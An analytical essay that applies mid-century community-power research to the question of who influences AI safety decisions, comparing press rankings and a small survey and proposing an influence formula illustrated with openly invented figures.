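In summer 2026 two publications named the most powerful people in AI, but they weren't measuring the same thing. Observer (2026) ranked Jensen Huang of Nvidia sixth. TIME left him off its list of a hundred, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang and Lisa Su snubbed by TIME’s 2026 list* (2026).

Social scientists had a similar problem in the 1950s when they tried to find out who really ran American cities. *Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) pointed out that sociologists kept finding that a few people held most of the power, while political scientists kept finding that many people shared it. The answer seemed to depend on how researchers looked for it.

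### Office, reputation and decisions

Domhoff's *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy* describes three ways to look for powerful people. One can ask who holds the top positions, who well-informed people say is powerful, or who gets their way when a policy is in dispute.

Mills (1956) looked at positions in *The Power Elite*, using evidence of social and business connections to argue that the people at the top of American corporations, government and the military formed a single overlapping elite. Anyone could do the same for AI by using public records to list founders, directors, ministers and agency heads and check who holds more than one post. Such a list would show, for example, how many people sit on both of OpenAI's boards. But it would have left out Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes in 2023, when they worked at a small nonprofit and helped devise the capability thresholds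 that later became law, while including Microsoft's observer on OpenAI's board, who isn't known to have changed any safety decision.

Floyd Hunter tried to identify Atlanta's most influential people by asking others who they were. For his 1953 study, which Domhoff describes in *Atlanta*, he collected 175 names from lists of business, government, civic and society leaders. Fourteen professionals who knew the city well picked out the most important ones, and Hunter kept the 40 with the most votes. He managed to interview 27 of them and asked who they thought mattered. They mostly named people already on the list, and only five others came up often enough for him to add them.

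The answers depended on how the question was worded. Most of the leaders called the chairman of Coca-Cola the most important man in Atlanta, but 21 of the 27 would have put the chairman of Georgia Power & Light in charge of a new policy committee. The Coca-Cola chairman was busy with state and national affairs and left most local matters to others.

A similar panel on AI safety would probably name Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. It would be less likely to name any of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers, because few people outside the field have heard of them. Hunter's critics similarly objected that a reputation might come from newspaper coverage, and that the choice of judges could bias the result. But when one sceptic, M. Kent Jennings, studied Atlanta a few years later, his own list included 23 of Hunter's top 27, and most of the people with a reputation for influence had influenced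 at least one issue he examined. Domhoff thinks this completely vindicates Hunter. The finding may not carry over to AI, because Atlanta's leaders lived in the same neighbourhood and sat on one another's boards, whereas a panel in San Francisco may have little idea who matters at DeepSeek.

Robert Dahl studied actual decisions about urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations in New Haven to see who got their proposals adopted, as Baldwin explains in *The Faces of Power Revisited*. Different people succeeded in each area. Influence over recent AI decisions seems similarly divided. Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings set terms for OpenAI's restructuring, and two appeals judges in Washington let the Pentagon keep its label on Anthropic.

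These decisions all happened in public, but most safety decisions don't. For example, OpenAI's safety committee had twice asked for a model to be delayed before its chairman, Zico Kolter, disclosed these requests in court. A researcher who traced only well-documented decisions would overrate politicians and judges and underrate people inside the companies.

According to Domhoff, a study of Dallas used all three methods and reached the same conclusion with each, which is a reason to combine them. Altman and Amodei would appear on the list each method produces for AI, so it's fairly safe to call them powerful. Someone who appears on only one list needs a closer look.

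### Matters that never come up for decision

Bachrach and Baratz thought Dahl had overlooked that a person can also win by keeping a matter off the agenda. Their later article, *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), calls this nondecision-making and defines it as limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures.

In one mild example, OpenAI's agreement with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack left out the question of whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. Someone who read only the findings would overlook the people who chose the questions. Companies can also avoid having to decide how to respond to a test result by not running the test.

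People also adjust their proposals to what they expect others to accept. Bachrach and Baratz give the example of a president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass. All his bills become law, but that doesn't mean he has power over Congress. SB 53 is a similar case. Scott Wiener proposed the bill and Newsom signed it, so by Dahl's method the influence was Wiener's. But Wiener had built the bill around the recommendations of Newsom's advisers, so much of the influence over its content was Newsom's, though he never had to use his veto.

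Bachrach and Baratz also warn against confusing the means of power with power itself. In one of their examples, an armed sentry orders an intruder to stop, the intruder keeps going, and the sentry shoots him. In their terms, the sentry used force but had no power, because the intruder didn't obey. A threat works only if the other person believes it and would lose more by refusing than by giving in. By this definition, Pete Hegseth had little power over Anthropic. He threatened the company, it kept its two restrictions on military use, and he carried out the threat. A list of his legal powers would have suggested that he could get more from the company than he did.

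Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, replied that the idea of nondecisions points to possible gaps but isn't a useful research tool, partly because it confuses covert control with a general bias in the system. For instance, no leading AI company lets its staff vote on releases. The more likely reason seems to be that hardly anyone expects a company to work that way, though executives may have quietly kept the idea off the agenda.

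Steven Lukes went further in 1974 and argued that people can exercise power by shaping what others want, so that no conflict arises. This could matter a great deal in AI. Many engineers who fear the technology share their executives' belief that a less careful competitor would build it anyway, so the executives don't need to order them to work on it.

But she may also have thought about the argument and found it convincing. Baldwin raises a similar objection to Lukes's discussion of steelworkers in Gary, Indiana, who put up with polluted air. Lukes assumed that they could have had cleaner air without losing jobs, and Baldwin replies that whether they could have is the central question. To show that a company had shaped its engineers' beliefs, one would at least need to know what they believed before they joined.

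### What TIME and Observer measure

Press rankings are the evidence most people see on this subject. TIME's editors and reporters spend months researching candidates and ask industry leaders and dozens of experts for recommendations, according to TIME (2025) for its third list and CafeF's *Công bố danh sách 100 người ảnh hưởng nhất thế giới AI* (2026) for the fourth. This resembles Hunter's method, except that Hunter counted votes, while TIME's editors seem to make the final choice.

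In 2023 Sam Jacobs, TIME's editor-in-chief, called the first TIME100 AI list "in many ways a map of the relationships and power centers" behind AI (Princeton University, *TIME magazine's TIME100 artificial intelligence list honors six Princetonians*, 2023). The 2026 list had a different purpose. In *How We Chose the 2026 TIME100 AI* (2026), Jacobs presents it as "the best new additions to our community of AI leaders". Its hundred names are grouped as leaders, innovators, shapers and thinkers. Sunnetci (2026) reports that Jacobs linked the selection to the year's news, such as Amodei's clash with the Pentagon and Larry Ellison's race to build data centres.

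This helps explain why Paris Hilton and Ben Affleck are on the list while Huang and Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, are not. Tom's Hardware notes that Mark Zuckerberg is missing too. The editors can't have been looking only for new people, since Amodei was also on the first list. A magazine has good reasons to vary its names from year to year, but a list that leaves out Zuckerberg, who can elect Meta's entire board, is a poor ranking of power.

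Observer ranks people only by how much they controlled the flow of capital in AI over the previous twelve months. Elon Musk comes first, followed by Sundar Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg and Altman. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, is 18th, while Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is 61st. Kolter isn't on the list, because he can help to stop an OpenAI release without moving any money.

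Capital matters for safety, since someone has to pay for every larger training run. But measuring a person's influence also requires asking what someone else would have done with the same money. Observer reports that Pichai's company, Alphabet, raised its capital spending from about $91 billion in 2025 to a planned $180 billion or more in 2026. Meta planned to go from $72 billion to as much as $145 billion over the same period. Since two very different chief executives were both roughly doubling their spending, someone else in Pichai's job would probably have spent heavily too.

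TIME's list is a rough guide to who is prominent in AI, and Observer's to who directs the funding. The lists can't show who changed a decision about safety because they don't start from such decisions.

### Twelve people describe their own power

In *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025) sent tailored questionnaires to 12 decision makers in universities, government, business and civil society. They published portraits of ten of them under invented names.

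Most participants said they felt able to change their organisations, particularly when an outside shock made change easier. But in the individual portraits, "Alex", who works on policy at an AI research institute, reported minimal influence there, and "Cameron", a senator, said he had little influence over the people he works with. Cameron relies on interest groups to understand the issues, but he asks each one who disagrees with it and why, and he stops trusting any group that leaves out a major objection. "Jaime", a civil servant who works on AI policy, attends government meetings as an observer and refused to answer most of the questions.

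Almost all respondents said that outsiders could contact them. Mackenzie and colleagues doubt this, because in practice most members of the public couldn't reach them. People may be just as wrong about their own influence.

The sample of 12 is also very small. If half of a random sample that size said they had real influence, the share of all such people who would say so could plausibly be from about 21% to 79%. This sample wasn't random. All 12 worked in North America or Europe, and one was a rabbi who had no concerns about AI in his work. Mackenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply more widely. A bigger survey would help with that, but it would still measure how much power people feel they have, and they can't see what would have happened without them any better than anyone else can.

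### Seven things to check

It makes more sense to start with a particular decision and ask the following about each person who might affect it:

- Authority. Kolter's committee can halt a release, while Anthropic's trustees can only choose directors who might. People without authority count too if they can persuade someone who has it.
- The chance of being pivotal. Voting measures give a rough figure for a board member, but for an adviser one has to look at how often the boss has followed the advice.
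- Replaceability, which depends on who would realistically get the job next. An average member of the public is the wrong comparison.
- The size of the effect. A six-week delay sounds large, but forecasters think Anthropic's postponed dangerous capabilities by only a few days.
- Timing. Ilya Sutskever had a decisive vote on OpenAI's board in November 2023 and lost his seat within days.
- Access to information. A director who never hears about a bad test result can't act on it.
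- Freedom to act against one's own interest. Baldwin complains that students of power neglect what it costs to use. Amazon, for example, would damage its own investment if it held back chips from Anthropic.

One can put rough numbers on three of these. For each decision, multiply the chance that the person is pivotal (*p*) by the chance that they would choose differently from a likely replacement (*d*) and by the size of the effect (*s*). Then add up the results for all the decisions the person can affect:

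influence = sum of *p* × *d* × *s*

The other four affect these numbers. Authority and timing determine which decisions belong in the sum and how large *p* is. Someone who is well informed and can withstand a loss is more likely to act differently from a replacement, which raises *d*.

Strictly speaking, *d* should cover only situations where the person is pivotal. For example, a director who goes along with a united board but sticks to her own position when it splits matters more than one would guess from her overall voting record.

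### A worked comparison

The figures below are invented and cover four people over one year. Effects are measured in points, where 100 points means making every frontier AI company much more careful for a year.

| Person | Decision | Pivotal (*p*) | Chooses differently (*d*) | Size (*s*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | Whether to sign a safety bill | 90% | 20% | 40 | 7.2 |
| Company founder | Whether to delay a training run | 80% | 25% | 15 | 3.0 |
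| Company founder | Whether to release a risky model | 80% | 10% | 40 | 3.2 |
| Head of safety testing | Which dangers to test for | 80% | 30% | 10 | 2.4 |
| Head of safety testing | What to recommend about the risky model | 25% | 30% | 40 | 3.0 |
| Chip supplier's chief executive | Whether to sell only to companies that pass a safety audit | 50% | 5% | 100 | 2.5 |

The governor comes first with 7.2, followed by the founder with 6.2, the head of testing with 5.4 and the supplier with 2.5. The founder has the most control over her company but doesn't win, because another founder facing the same competitors would usually do the same. The supplier could have the largest effect of all, but hardly anyone in his job would turn away customers. (The scores of different people shouldn't be added together, since the founder and the head of testing both affect the same release.)

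Now change one number for each person by ten percentage points:

| Person | Change | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier's chief executive | *d* rises from 5% to 15% | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Head of safety testing | *p* for the risky model rises from 25% to 35% | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Company founder | *d* for the training run falls from 25% to 15% | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Governor | *d* falls from 20% to 10% | 7.2 | 3.6 |

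The order is now reversed. Adding ten percentage points matters most when the original figure is small, so going from 5% to 15% triples the supplier's score. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, because no big chip company has publicly tried anything like this.

There is a little more evidence about governors, since Newsom and Kathy Hochul both rejected a ban on dangerous releases. This suggests that many governors in their position would have done the same, so *d* may be low. But two cases aren't many, and both governors are Democrats who run states with large technology or financial industries.

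Errors in the inputs also multiply. If the true value of each input could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, the true score could be anywhere from an eighth of the calculated score to eight times it. A difference like that between 7.2 and 6.2 is therefore too small to be meaningful.

The method is more useful for ruling people out. A customer with a one-in-a-million chance of changing a company's policy scores almost zero, whatever the other numbers are. The method also shows what to find out next, which here would be what the governor's likely successor thinks of the bill and how often the company has held back a model on the advice of its head of testing.

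### Being well placed and choosing well

A high score means a person can make a large difference, for better or worse. Musk, who controls SpaceX, comes first in Observer's index. He helped found OpenAI because he was worried about AI, and he supported SB 1047. But according to International Business Times' *TIME Reveals 2026 List of the 100 Most Influential People in AI* (2026), TIME's profile of him mentions that his AI company, xAI, came seventh out of nine in the Future of Life Institute's latest safety ranking. xAI also introduced stronger safeguards only after reports that people were using its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of women and children without consent.

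The formula can include this. Suppose that when the founder in the first table departs from what a replacement would do, she makes the safer choice 60% of the time and the more dangerous one 40%. If good and bad choices have equally large effects, her expected benefit is 6.2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 1.24. A head of testing has a weaker position, but if she makes the safer choice 90% of the time, her expected benefit is 5.4 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 4.32, more than three times the founder's.

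These percentages are even harder to estimate than the others. People's sacrifices are probably better evidence than their statements. Jacob Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic equity, clearly meant his warning, though he could still have been wrong. The percentages also depend on who is judging. Someone who wants all frontier development to stop would give almost every founder a low percentage, including founders who delay training runs. If the founder in the example made the safer choice only 40% of the time, her expected benefit would be −1.24, and giving her more control over the company would make it more negative.
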